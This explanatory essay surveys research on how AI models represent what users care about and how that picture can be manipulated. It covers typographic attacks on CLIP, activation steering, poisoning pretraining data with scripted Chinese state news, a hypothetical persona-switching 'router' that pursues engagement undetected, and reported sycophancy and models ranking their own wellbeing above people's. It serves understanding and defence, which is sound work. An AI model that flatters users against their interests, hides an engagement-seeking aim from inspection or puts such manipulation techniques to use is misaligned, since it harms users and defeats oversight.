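# How AI models' learned picture of what users care about can be manipulated, and the harms that follow

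## What a model learns from the internet about people

A large language model is a program that developers train to predict text, most of it from the internet. People wrote most of that text, much of it about themselves and each other, so a program that predicts it well ends up holding a great deal of information about what people want, believe and fear. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When a chatbot answers a worried question gently, the gentleness depends on numbers the model learned in training, though it can look as if the model cares about what the user cares about. Several parties can change those numbers, including the developer, the business that runs the service, the people who rate answers, and strangers who publish web pages. Some do it as an attack, while others mean no harm and may not notice that they have changed anything.

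### The apple and the iPod

An old example from image recognition shows the weakness in a simple form. In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that learns from pictures paired with captions. CLIP turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and it labels a picture with the candidate caption whose list is closest. Two months later OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* described single units inside CLIP that respond to one idea in several forms. A "Spider-Man" unit responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero. This helps CLIP recognise sketches and cartoons, but it also means that CLIP can mistake a written word for the thing it names. When the researchers taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, and Gizmodo reported that it did so with more confidence than it had shown in the correct answer.

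One unit in CLIP responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The part of the system that picks a label treats that unit's activity as evidence for "piggy bank", whether a picture or text triggered it. Dollar signs written across a photograph of a dog can therefore make CLIP label it "piggy bank". In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) measured how often this works by printing short text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 test images. The word "trash" produced the label "waste container" 95.4% of the time, "shark" produced "great white shark" 62.2% of the time, and the dollar signs produced "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time. The text changed between 7% and 8.5% of the pixels.

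Researchers have tested many more models since 2021. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) used 1,162 photographs of hundreds of objects beside handwritten sticky notes, and each model had to choose between the object and the word on the note. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than on the same photographs with the writing covered up. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 97.8% to 36.6%, so it chose the word on the note almost two times in three. Large commercial chatbots did far better: GPT-4o fell from 99.5% to 96.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 99.3% to 91.1%.

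The problem persists because several newer systems that combine vision and language still contain CLIP's image-reading component, as Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. They traced the error to particular attention heads, small components that move information from one part of the image to another, and improved accuracy by switching off or reweighting the heads that respond most to written text. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) applies the same attack to household robots, using stickers. The *SCAM* results hint at why bigger systems resist the attack better. The CLIP component used in the LLaVA models scored only 33.9% on the labelled photographs by itself, but 58.4% when attached to a language model with 7 billion parameters and 84.9% with one of 34 billion. The visual component was the same each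 time, so the larger language model was apparently better at recovering from the misleading input.

### Why predicting text means modelling people

A language model learns about people from text, in a stage of training called pretraining. The model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, a chapter or a forum thread, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. Developers repeat this over a large share of the public internet.

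*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by three researchers at Anthropic, argues that pretraining teaches a model about beliefs and wishes even though nothing in the procedure mentions them. Its example is a short story that a model completed after pretraining and before any further training. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months. He writes her a lukewarm reference, and her chances fade. To continue such a story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what Linda and David each want and what Linda doesn't know.

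An example with invented numbers shows how training pushes a model to represent people's motives. Suppose the training data includes a story with this plot, and the model must predict the missing word, "lukewarm", in "he gave her a … reference". A model that tracks only which words tend to come before "reference" might put most of its probability on "glowing" and 0.05 on "lukewarm", for an error of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If its internal numbers also represented David's rival ambition, it might put 0.40 on "lukewarm", for an error of about 0.9. Training pushes the weights toward the smaller error wherever someone's motives affect the next word, including in a politician's speeches and in a forum quarrel, where the next post depends on who is offended and why.

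This is a good reason to expect some modelling of minds, though it doesn't show how much. Training favours a model of David only to the extent that it lowers prediction error, and shortcuts will often work nearly as well. Rivals in fiction often betray each other, and a language model could predict "lukewarm" nearly as well from that regularity alone. To find out whether a given language model has a real picture of the user, researchers have to inspect the model itself.

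### Representations, directions and probes

When a model processes a message, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A representation is a pattern in those numbers that stands for something, such as a word, a topic, a user's age or a character trait. Researchers sometimes find a single number that represents a property, as with CLIP's spider unit, but often they don't. OpenAI noticed that CLIP could identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but never found a San Francisco unit. They suspected that the information lay along a direction or in some more complicated shape. A direction is a line in the space of the model's numbers along which one property increases or decreases, and it usually involves many numbers. Much current research, including that of Liu and colleagues, uses the working assumption that a model's internal state is roughly a sum of such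 directions in varying amounts.

Goh and colleagues found that CLIP has fewer units for emotions than English has words for them, so it represents the other emotions by combining units. It represents "bored" as relaxed plus grumpy and "jealous" as success plus grumpy, and a unit that responds to mental illness contributes to "anxious". Some ingredients are less defensible, such as the unit for Asian culture that contributes to "pressured". CLIP learned these combinations from whatever appeared alongside each word in its training data.

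To read a property off a representation, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that they train for the purpose. They collect messages for which they already know the answer, record the model's internal numbers for each, and look for a set of weightings that separates the two groups. If **h** is the list of internal numbers and **w** the list of weightings, then

score = **w** · **h** = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃

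for a model with only three numbers. Here is an invented probe for "the user is anxious", with **w** = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and the rule that any score above 1 counts as anxious.

| Message (invented) | **h** | w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My test results are three days late. Is that normal?" | (1.5, −0.4, 1.0) | 1.20 + 0.20 + 0.30 | 1.70 |
| "When does the clinic open?" | (0.2, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.16 − 0.30 + 0.15 | 0.01 |
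| "Write a scene in which a patient panics." | (1.4, 0.1, 0.9) | 1.12 − 0.05 + 0.27 | 1.34 |

The probe is right about the first two messages but wrong about the third, because the writer is a calm novelist and the panic belongs to a character. As with the apple and the iPod, words about a thing have produced much the same numbers as the thing itself.

A high probe score shows that the information is present in the model's numbers, but the model may not use it when composing an answer. The score also depends only on those numbers. Adding 2**w** to the numbers for the clinic question raises its score from 0.01 to 1.97, even though nobody has become more anxious. Researchers call this kind of addition activation steering when they make it inside a running model to change its behaviour.

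### From text predictor to assistant

A model fresh from pretraining, which researchers call a base model, continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *LLMs roleplay characters* notes that, given a request, such a model may well continue the request itself, for example by making up further requirements. A simple remedy is to format the text as a transcript between a user and a helpful assistant, ending just where the assistant is about to speak. The most probable continuation is then a helpful reply. One early version of this method, from Askell and colleagues in 2021, placed fourteen example conversations before the user's question.

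Developers also change the model's weights, in stages known together as post-training. In fine-tuning, they train the existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to typical requests. In training from feedback, they reinforce answers that people prefer and discourage the rest. People can't rate every answer by hand, so a second model, the reward model, usually learns to predict their preferences and scores the answers.

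*The persona selection model*, by Marks and colleagues, argues that post-training mostly selects from what a model has already learned about people. It compares a base model to an author with a huge cast of characters, or personas, drawn from real people, fiction and stories about AI. Post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users then converse with that character. More formally, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over personas. Each post-training example pairs an input with an approved answer and serves as evidence for the personas that would have given that answer, raising their probability. The result is still a distribution, so the context of a conversation can shift which version of the Assistant appears. The paper also claims that the persona's behaviour largely determines how the product behaves.

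The second claim has the form of Bayes' rule, P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, persona) × P(persona). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a base model assigns probability 0.9 to a frank Assistant and 0.1 to a flatterer. A user submits a weak poem, and the approved answer calls it brilliant. The frank character would say so with probability 0.1 and the flatterer with probability 0.8. The products are 0.09 and 0.08, so one example raises the flatterer's probability from 10% to 47%, and a second like it raises it to 88%. Real training moves in much smaller steps, but the example illustrates the theory's distinctive claim that praise for one weak poem is evidence about character and so affects answers on subjects unrelated to poetry.

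Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas, who described language models as models of agents in 2022, and the pseudonymous writer janus. Janus's essay *Simulators*, also from 2022, develops the underlying intuition at length, as *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* explains.

The evidence is suggestive. Internal features that researchers identify in a base model mostly carry over to the post-trained version, as one would expect if post-training selects among existing characters and builds few new ones. In an experiment cited by Marks and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model responded in German, so a description alone had changed its behaviour.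 The theory also offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. However, most of these results predate the 2026 post, and a theory about which traits go with which behaviour can be adjusted somewhat to fit results that are already known. Successful predictions of new results would be stronger evidence.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they set out a range of views. At one end, the underlying model has its own aims and merely plays the Assistant. At the other, it has no aims and resembles an operating system on which the character runs. Between these is what they call a router, the possibility most directly relevant to users. If a developer trained a model to maximise engagement, the model might come to switch between personas until one held the user's attention. The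 system as a whole would then behave as if it aimed to keep people engaged, but no single persona would have that aim, so someone who examined only the persona on display would find nothing wrong with it.

In one experiment, Marks and colleagues found that the Assistant's traits also affect text the model writes in the user's voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who would set a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads, and ask for help with poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The text stopped at "it came up", so the model had to continue the user's sentence. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues don't think this decides between the views, and that seems right, since each view can explain the result. It does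 count against the extreme position that a post-trained model remains a pure predictor of text. They add that much heavier post-training might make models less like characters than they are now.

### Representing a wish, acting on it, and serving a person's interests

A model that represents what a user wants will not necessarily act on it, and acting on it will not necessarily serve the user's interests. David represents Linda's wish quite accurately but acts against it. Confidence tricksters are presumably better than most people at working out what others hope for, and they use that skill to cheat them.

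Suppose a user describes a mole that has changed shape and plainly hopes to hear that it is nothing. The model's internal numbers may accurately represent that hope, and a probe could confirm this. Finding out whether the model is disposed to act on the hope requires many observations of its behaviour, including some where the operator's instructions or the model's earlier training push against doing so. If the model does act on it and tells her not to worry, it gives her the answer she wanted but fails to serve her interests, because she needs to see a doctor. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. A model needs a good representation of a user's wishes to flatter her effectively. Determining whether an answer served her interests requires looking at what happened to her afterwards.

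The distinction matters for manipulation because an outsider can change a model's representation of the user without changing its disposition to help, or the reverse. False information about a user corrupts the representation, so even an entirely helpful assistant tries to satisfy a wish the user never had. Someone can also change the disposition while the representation stays accurate. This is arguably worse for the user, because the assistant then uses their real hopes and fears to serve someone else's purposes.

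### Who can change the picture, and where

Marks and colleagues gather evidence that this kind of change can happen at several stages of a model's development and use. Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of badly behaved AI to pretraining data and got a worse-behaved assistant after post-training, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and showed that training data can strengthen or weaken them. Examples in the conversation can do the same, as can the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service's operator puts before every conversation. Many assistants also use retrieval, looking up web pages or documents to answer a question, which provides another point of access.

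| Point of access | What a change there affects | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The stock of facts and characters in every assistant that developers build on the model | The developer, who selects the text; anyone whose writing ends up in the collection, including governments and large publishers |
| Fine-tuning data | The habits and character of one version of the model | The developer; customers of fine-tuning services; anyone who downloads a model with public weights; contributors to shared datasets |
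| Feedback | Which answers score well, and hence which dispositions grow | Paid raters; users who press an approval button; the developer, who decides how much each signal counts |
| Internal activations | The running model's picture of its user or of its own character, while the intervention lasts | Whoever holds the weights: the developer, or anyone at all if the weights are public |
| Instructions | One conversation, or every conversation on a service | The operator, through the system prompt; the user; anyone who gets text into an assistant's stored memory |
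| Retrieved pages | Answers to questions that set off a search | Anyone whose page the search returns |

The widest range of people can influence pretraining data and retrieved pages, because anyone can publish a web page without dealing with the developer. A retrieved page stops mattering when the search no longer returns it, but text used in pretraining can affect the model for as long as the model stays in use, even if the publisher took the page down long ago.

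## How well models represent what users care about

When someone distorts a model's picture of people, how much users lose depends on how good that picture was to begin with. The available tests suggest that models hold usable information about what people value, but that it reflects some people's values more than others', and that some models mix up different kinds of value.

### Which situation is more pleasant

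An early experiment, now mainly of historical interest, looked for this information in a model that nobody had trained to judge wellbeing. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), written for the research organisation FAR AI, used about 23,000 pairs of short descriptions from ETHICS, a public collection of moral judgements. In one pair, somebody buys a new toothbrush, and the bristles either feel soft or hurt the gums. The correct answer is the description that a typical person from the United States would find more pleasant.

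The most successful test used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, a model that turns a text into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding, and writes no replies. The method had five steps:

1. Put descriptions S and T into a template, such as "S is more pleasant than T", and record the embedding.
2. Swap S and T and record the embedding again.
3. Subtract the second list from the first, so that whatever the two orderings share largely cancels out.
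4. Do this for all the training pairs, put the results on a common scale, and find the direction along which they vary most. The standard technique for this is principal component analysis.
5. Use the human answers to decide which end of that direction means "more pleasant". A new pair's position along it then gives the prediction.

In a made-up example, one ordering gives (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and the other gives (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), so the difference is (0.8, 0, −0.4). The middle number, which might relate to toothbrushes in general, cancels out because it is the same in both.

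This single direction picked the more pleasant situation 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large, an older model fine-tuned on the whole ETHICS training set, scored 74.6%. The comparison favors the single direction a little, because 73.7% was the best result across fourteen models and seven templates, and a template that helped one model could hurt another. When the researchers embedded each description separately, the best score was 68.4%.

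It is also unclear how much the model worked out unaided. The people who built the dataset wrote pairs that differ in pleasantness, so it isn't surprising that the differences between embeddings vary most along something like pleasantness. Freire and colleagues count the choice of dataset and template as weak forms of supervision. The experiment does show that an embedding contains a good deal of information about wellbeing, which is easy to find once someone knows where to look. Even so, the direction gave the wrong answer for about one pair in four.

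### Rankings inferred from forced choices

A chat model's choices may also reveal its own ranking of outcomes. This ranking is separate from the model's picture of the user, but it matters to users because an assistant that gives advice has to weigh outcomes they never mentioned. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the choices of 23 models among 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. Each prompt offered two outcomes, labelled A and B, and required a one-letter answer. The researchers presented each pair ten times in each order and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

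They then fitted a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the model picks more readily. Since a model's answers vary from one try to the next, each outcome *o* gets a bell curve with average μ(*o*) and variance σ²(*o*). The probability of picking *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose a kayak has an average of 1.0, a coffee mug 0.2 and a parking fine −0.3, each with variance 0.5. The formula predicts that the model picks the kayak over the mug 79% of the time, the mug over the fine 69%, and the kayak over the fine 90%. With 500 outcomes there are almost 125,000 possible pairs, and the function has only 1,000 adjustable numbers to account for them. It can do so only if the choices are fairly consistent.

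For GPT-4o, a utility function fitted to some of the pairs predicted the model's choice in 92.0% of the others, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The fit was better for models that scored higher on a standard test of general knowledge. Circular preferences, in which a model picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, fell below 1% in the largest models. Probes could predict the utilities from the internal numbers of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but did hardly better than chance on one with a billion.

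Some of the rankings were objectionable. To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people saved, *N*, and fitted a curve U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* for each country. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people.

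But a ratio like ten to one can come from a fairly weak tendency. If two countries' curves both have *a* = 0.2, a utility gap of 0.46 gives an exchange rate of e^(0.46/0.2), or about ten. With the variances from the kayak example, a model with that gap would favour the preferred country only 68% of the time when choosing between equal numbers of lives. These figures are invented, but they show why an exchange rate shouldn't be used as a substitute for the choices behind it.

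Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's rankings. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another language model played six Americans with profiles drawn from census data. On new questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They aimed to reduce political bias, but the method would work with any set of target votes, and they acknowledge that someone could use it to instil harmful values.

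### Do the rankings survive a change of question?

Critics doubt that forced choices measure anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same eleven countries using two answer scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose "no preference" in every comparison. They conclude that the apparent preferences come largely from how researchers ask the question.

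Other measurements are just as fragile. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tests models on two familiar dilemmas. In one, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley away from several people and toward one. In the other, the bystander has to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Rewording the prompt shifted the models' answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. The paper argues that no wording gives special access to a model's underlying disposition. But people's moral judgements also change with order and wording, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out, and few would conclude from this that people have no values.

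Mazeika and colleagues addressed part of this by repeating their measurements on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, different phrasings and option labels, and in the middle of long programming logs. The resulting rankings correlated strongly with one another. The researchers also found that models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for, which they interpret as a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it. For instance, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but picked the same outcome in either order when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted functions more accurate.

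That is a reasonable reply to the objections about wording and order, at least for general rankings of outcomes, but it doesn't address the missing middle option. The result of Khan and colleagues also doesn't show that the bias is absent. A model may have learned that "no preference" is the proper answer to a question about the worth of nationalities and still favor some of them when it has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly. Which measurement matters depends on the task. A user who asks whether all lives have equal value will probably get the egalitarian answer, while one who asks for a single charity to support is giving the assistant something closer to a forced choice.

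A stable ranking might still have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) replicated the coherence result on seven newer models, where fitted functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Language models acting as judges compared entries without knowing which outcome the prompt had promised.

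Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the model that the competition was important and that it had to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the judges could recognise better work. Zhou and Ackerman infer that the rankings don't motivate models the way desires motivate people. They didn't test the most advanced models, and a ranking could affect a model's behaviour without affecting its effort. They cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' advice about donations does reflect their preferences. This is more worrying for users than an effect on effort, because someone who asks for advice may never see the ranking behind it.

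### Moral goodness and other kinds of good

People use the word "good" for a kind act, a correct sentence and an expensive watch, and they rarely confuse the three, but a model that learned the word from text might. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences in which moral goodness and grammatical correctness varied independently. One describes donating a kidney to save a stranger, and another describes selling counterfeit cancer medicine to desperate patients. Each appears both in correct English and with increasing numbers of mistakes. Human volunteers rated the sentences from −10 to +10, one group for morality and another for grammar. The two groups' ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

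Each of the 68 sentences in a second set described a good or bad deed with an object of known price in the background, such as a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega watch. Seven models rated the sentences, and the table gives correlations for six of them. A model that kept the kinds of value separate would have correlations close to zero in the second and fourth columns of figures.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Price ratings and real prices | Price ratings and human moral ratings |
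|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.41 | −0.04 |

Qwen's price ratings followed the morality of the scene far more closely than the price of the object, although it rated the same objects quite well when they appeared alone. It also gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop a grammar rating of −3.77. Grammar and price, however, hardly affected the models' moral ratings, which closely matched human ones. The newer commercial models did much better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is missing from the table, kept grammar and morality about as separate as people do.

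Cho and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the three models with public weights. They averaged the internal numbers for morally good sentences, subtracted the average for bad ones, and treated the result as a direction for moral goodness. With **d** for that direction, scaled to length 1, and **x** for the model's internal numbers, they changed the running model by

**x**′ = **x** − α (**d** · **x**) **d**

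Setting α to 1 removes the moral component of **x** and setting it to 2 reverses it, so a component of 3 would become 0 in the first case and −3 in the second. As expected, the intervention made moral judgements worse. But reversing the component improved ratings of grammar and price. At the most responsive layer of Qwen, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Moral information had therefore been interfering with the other judgements. This is much stronger evidence than correlations alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

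The same overlap was present in versions of these models that had only been pretrained, so feedback from human raters can't be the whole explanation. It was also present in embedding models from OpenAI and Google, even though those companies' newer chat models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0, kept grammar and morality apart in their ratings. With the older and smaller models, someone who asks for help with the English in a statement about abuse could get a low mark because of what happened to them. Because of the overlap, someone who adjusts one kind of value inside a model may also unintentionally change another.

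### Whose values

The pleasantness experiment relied on American judgements, and American text has shaped models too. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from June to October 2021 on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3, before developers had done much to adjust its behaviour. Over 93% of the model's training data was in English. The researchers asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries, then compared the values in each summary with those in the original.

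When GPT-3 summarized Australia's firearms policy, it presented the policy as a threat to liberty. It turned a feminist critique by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice based on gender stereotypes, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for controlling immigration. It better preserved the values in documents from the United Nations and UNESCO, perhaps because negotiators from many countries had already agreed on the wording. Nobody intended these changes, but a reader who relied on the firearms summary would have come away with an objection that wasn't in the original.

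Johnson and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and it can't establish how often such distortions occurred. Nobody can repeat the work, because the model's answers improved noticeably between the first and second rounds of testing and the original version no longer exists. The study is mainly useful as a record of what pretraining on mostly English text can do with little correction afterwards.

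*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) later found a different fault when it compared models' descriptions of national cultures with survey data. The models placed all countries close together near the middle of almost every scale, which differed markedly from the survey results. A user from a country with unusual values would get something like a global average.

Khan and colleagues tried to correct this by telling five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer 180 survey questions as people from each of 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. After the researchers used software to optimise the prompt, the ratio was still 1.94, so another country's answers would on average have been a closer match than the models' answers. Part of the gap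 may be an artefact, since a national figure summarises many people and so tends to be less extreme than any one set of answers.

The same study found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. This makes any single claim that a model "has Western values" hard to trust. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact ratios may not hold for current systems.

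### One particular user

A country's average opinion is of limited help to an assistant booking a holiday for one person. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models' estimates of an individual's preferences. The model receives a description, in ordinary language, of what the person wants and answers questions about flights, apartment rentals or hotel rooms. An offer's worth to the person is the dollar value they place on the item minus its price. The study checks whether any one set of dollar values could account for all of the model's answers, and finds that none can.

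Suppose a traveller says she hates early starts. A model values the dawn flight at $150 for her and the afternoon flight at $210, a difference of $60, but when asked to compare the two directly, it puts the difference at $100. These answers are inconsistent, so at least one must be wrong about her, provided that her preferences fit a dollar scale at all. Consistent answers can be wrong too, since a model could give them about a traveller who doesn't exist. A consistency test can therefore expose mistakes, but it can't show how often a model is right about real people. Models also estimate a user's age, gender or class, but these estimates don't show how well a model knows what the user wants, because people of the same age and class want different things.

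An assistant can improve its estimates by learning from the user's reactions. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, simulated this with a learning program that repeatedly chose one of ten actions and received a score based on human moral judgements. The program started with a fixed table of how similar the actions were, which in some runs came from a language model. When the table more closely matched people's sense of similarity, the program learned faster and chose fewer harmful actions while learning. After being penalised for stealing sweets, for example, it could avoid worse thefts without trying them.

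The paper's mathematical analysis adds that errors about how new actions resemble familiar ones do more damage than errors about how familiar actions resemble each other. The experiment used simulated learning, not real chatbot users, but the result suggests that skew in a model's general picture of what people care about carries over into personalisation. A model probably knows widely shared preferences, such as wanting a toothbrush that doesn't hurt the gums. A user whose values differ from those in most of the training text will have to correct the model more often, and until then it may act on other people's preferences.

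## State-controlled news in the training data

A model's picture of what people value depends on what they have published, and in many countries the government strongly influences what gets published. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues examine whether such control affects chatbots made abroad by companies the government doesn't regulate. In five studies, they trace Chinese state news from newspapers to chatbot answers, and in a sixth they look for a similar effect in 37 other countries.

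### Official text in a public training set

Central offices of the Chinese state sometimes direct newspapers to print text that officials have written. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that several members of the team had traced to such scripts in earlier research. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought through officially approved reading, and call the whole collection state-coordinated media.

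They then searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training set made from Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages that many developers draw on. The Chinese part of CulturaX has about 189 million documents. To detect copying, the researchers split each document into overlapping runs of five words. If **a** and **b** list how often each run occurs in two documents, then

similarity = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

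where |**a**| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in **a**. Suppose that each document contains 100 different runs, once each, and that they have 20 in common. The similarity is 20 / (10 × 10), or 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them, respectively, involved copying from each other or from a common source.

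Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues also report that documents matching state-coordinated text outnumber those matching the wording of Chinese Wikipedia by about 12 to 1. The ratio was about 41 to 1 when they identified Wikipedia by its web address, but that method misses Wikipedia text on other sites, whereas they counted state-coordinated text wherever it appeared.

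Most of the matching documents share only some passages with a state news article, and only about 12% came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Official phrasing has evidently spread well beyond official outlets, so a developer who excluded every state newspaper would still train on a lot of it.

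### Phrases that commercial models remember

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose what their models trained on, so outsiders can't search it as Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX. But models sometimes reproduce text that appeared often in training. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated documents from the rest of CulturaX. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each model's ending with the real one. They counted a phrase as memorised if fewer than about four in ten characters needed changing to match the original.

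The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, which included standard website disclaimers. But many of the state phrases are slogans, such as one that lists the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences", and a model could have picked these up from a local government notice. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the models trained on official language than that they trained on particular newspaper articles. To address this, the researchers also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely reprinted articles, and models could reproduce some of those too.

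### Adding scripted news to a model

A model can train on official text without being swayed by it, so the researchers ran an experiment to measure the effect. They used Llama 2 13B, a model with public weights and 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted;
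- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, similar in topic, date and length;
- random documents from CulturaX that didn't match state-coordinated media.

The random documents show what any extra Chinese text would do, and the unscripted articles show what ordinary state-controlled news would do. Every version then received the same fine-tuning in English so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the fine-tuning. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

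After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. All three sets of documents pushed the answers in this direction, the scripted articles most strongly. The researchers also asked, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on 64,000 random web documents both answered yes. The version trained on as many unscripted articles answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted articles called China "a democratic country".

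This is the best evidence of cause in the article, because the versions differed only in the added text. However, the 80% figure counts how often an answer was more favourable but not by how much, so a slightly warmer tone counts the same as a complete reversal. The model was also trained on the articles at the end of pretraining, when text tends to affect a model more. In a commercial model's training, they would probably be mixed in with everything else. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, and they can't say how closely it resembles commercial training.

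The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the added articles. It also appeared in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less strongly in Korean, in proportion to how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. English answers shifted too. If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated media in the same way, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

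### The same question in Chinese and English

The researchers registered their plan, then tested this first on GPT-3.5. They asked it the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could read each pair in one language without knowing which answer had been in Chinese. The research assistants chose the originally Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects they chose it 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

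Waight and colleagues extended the test to more systems, using language models as judges. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable for 72.6% of the China questions with GPT-3.5 and 84.0% with GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, so greater capability didn't remove the difference. Questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

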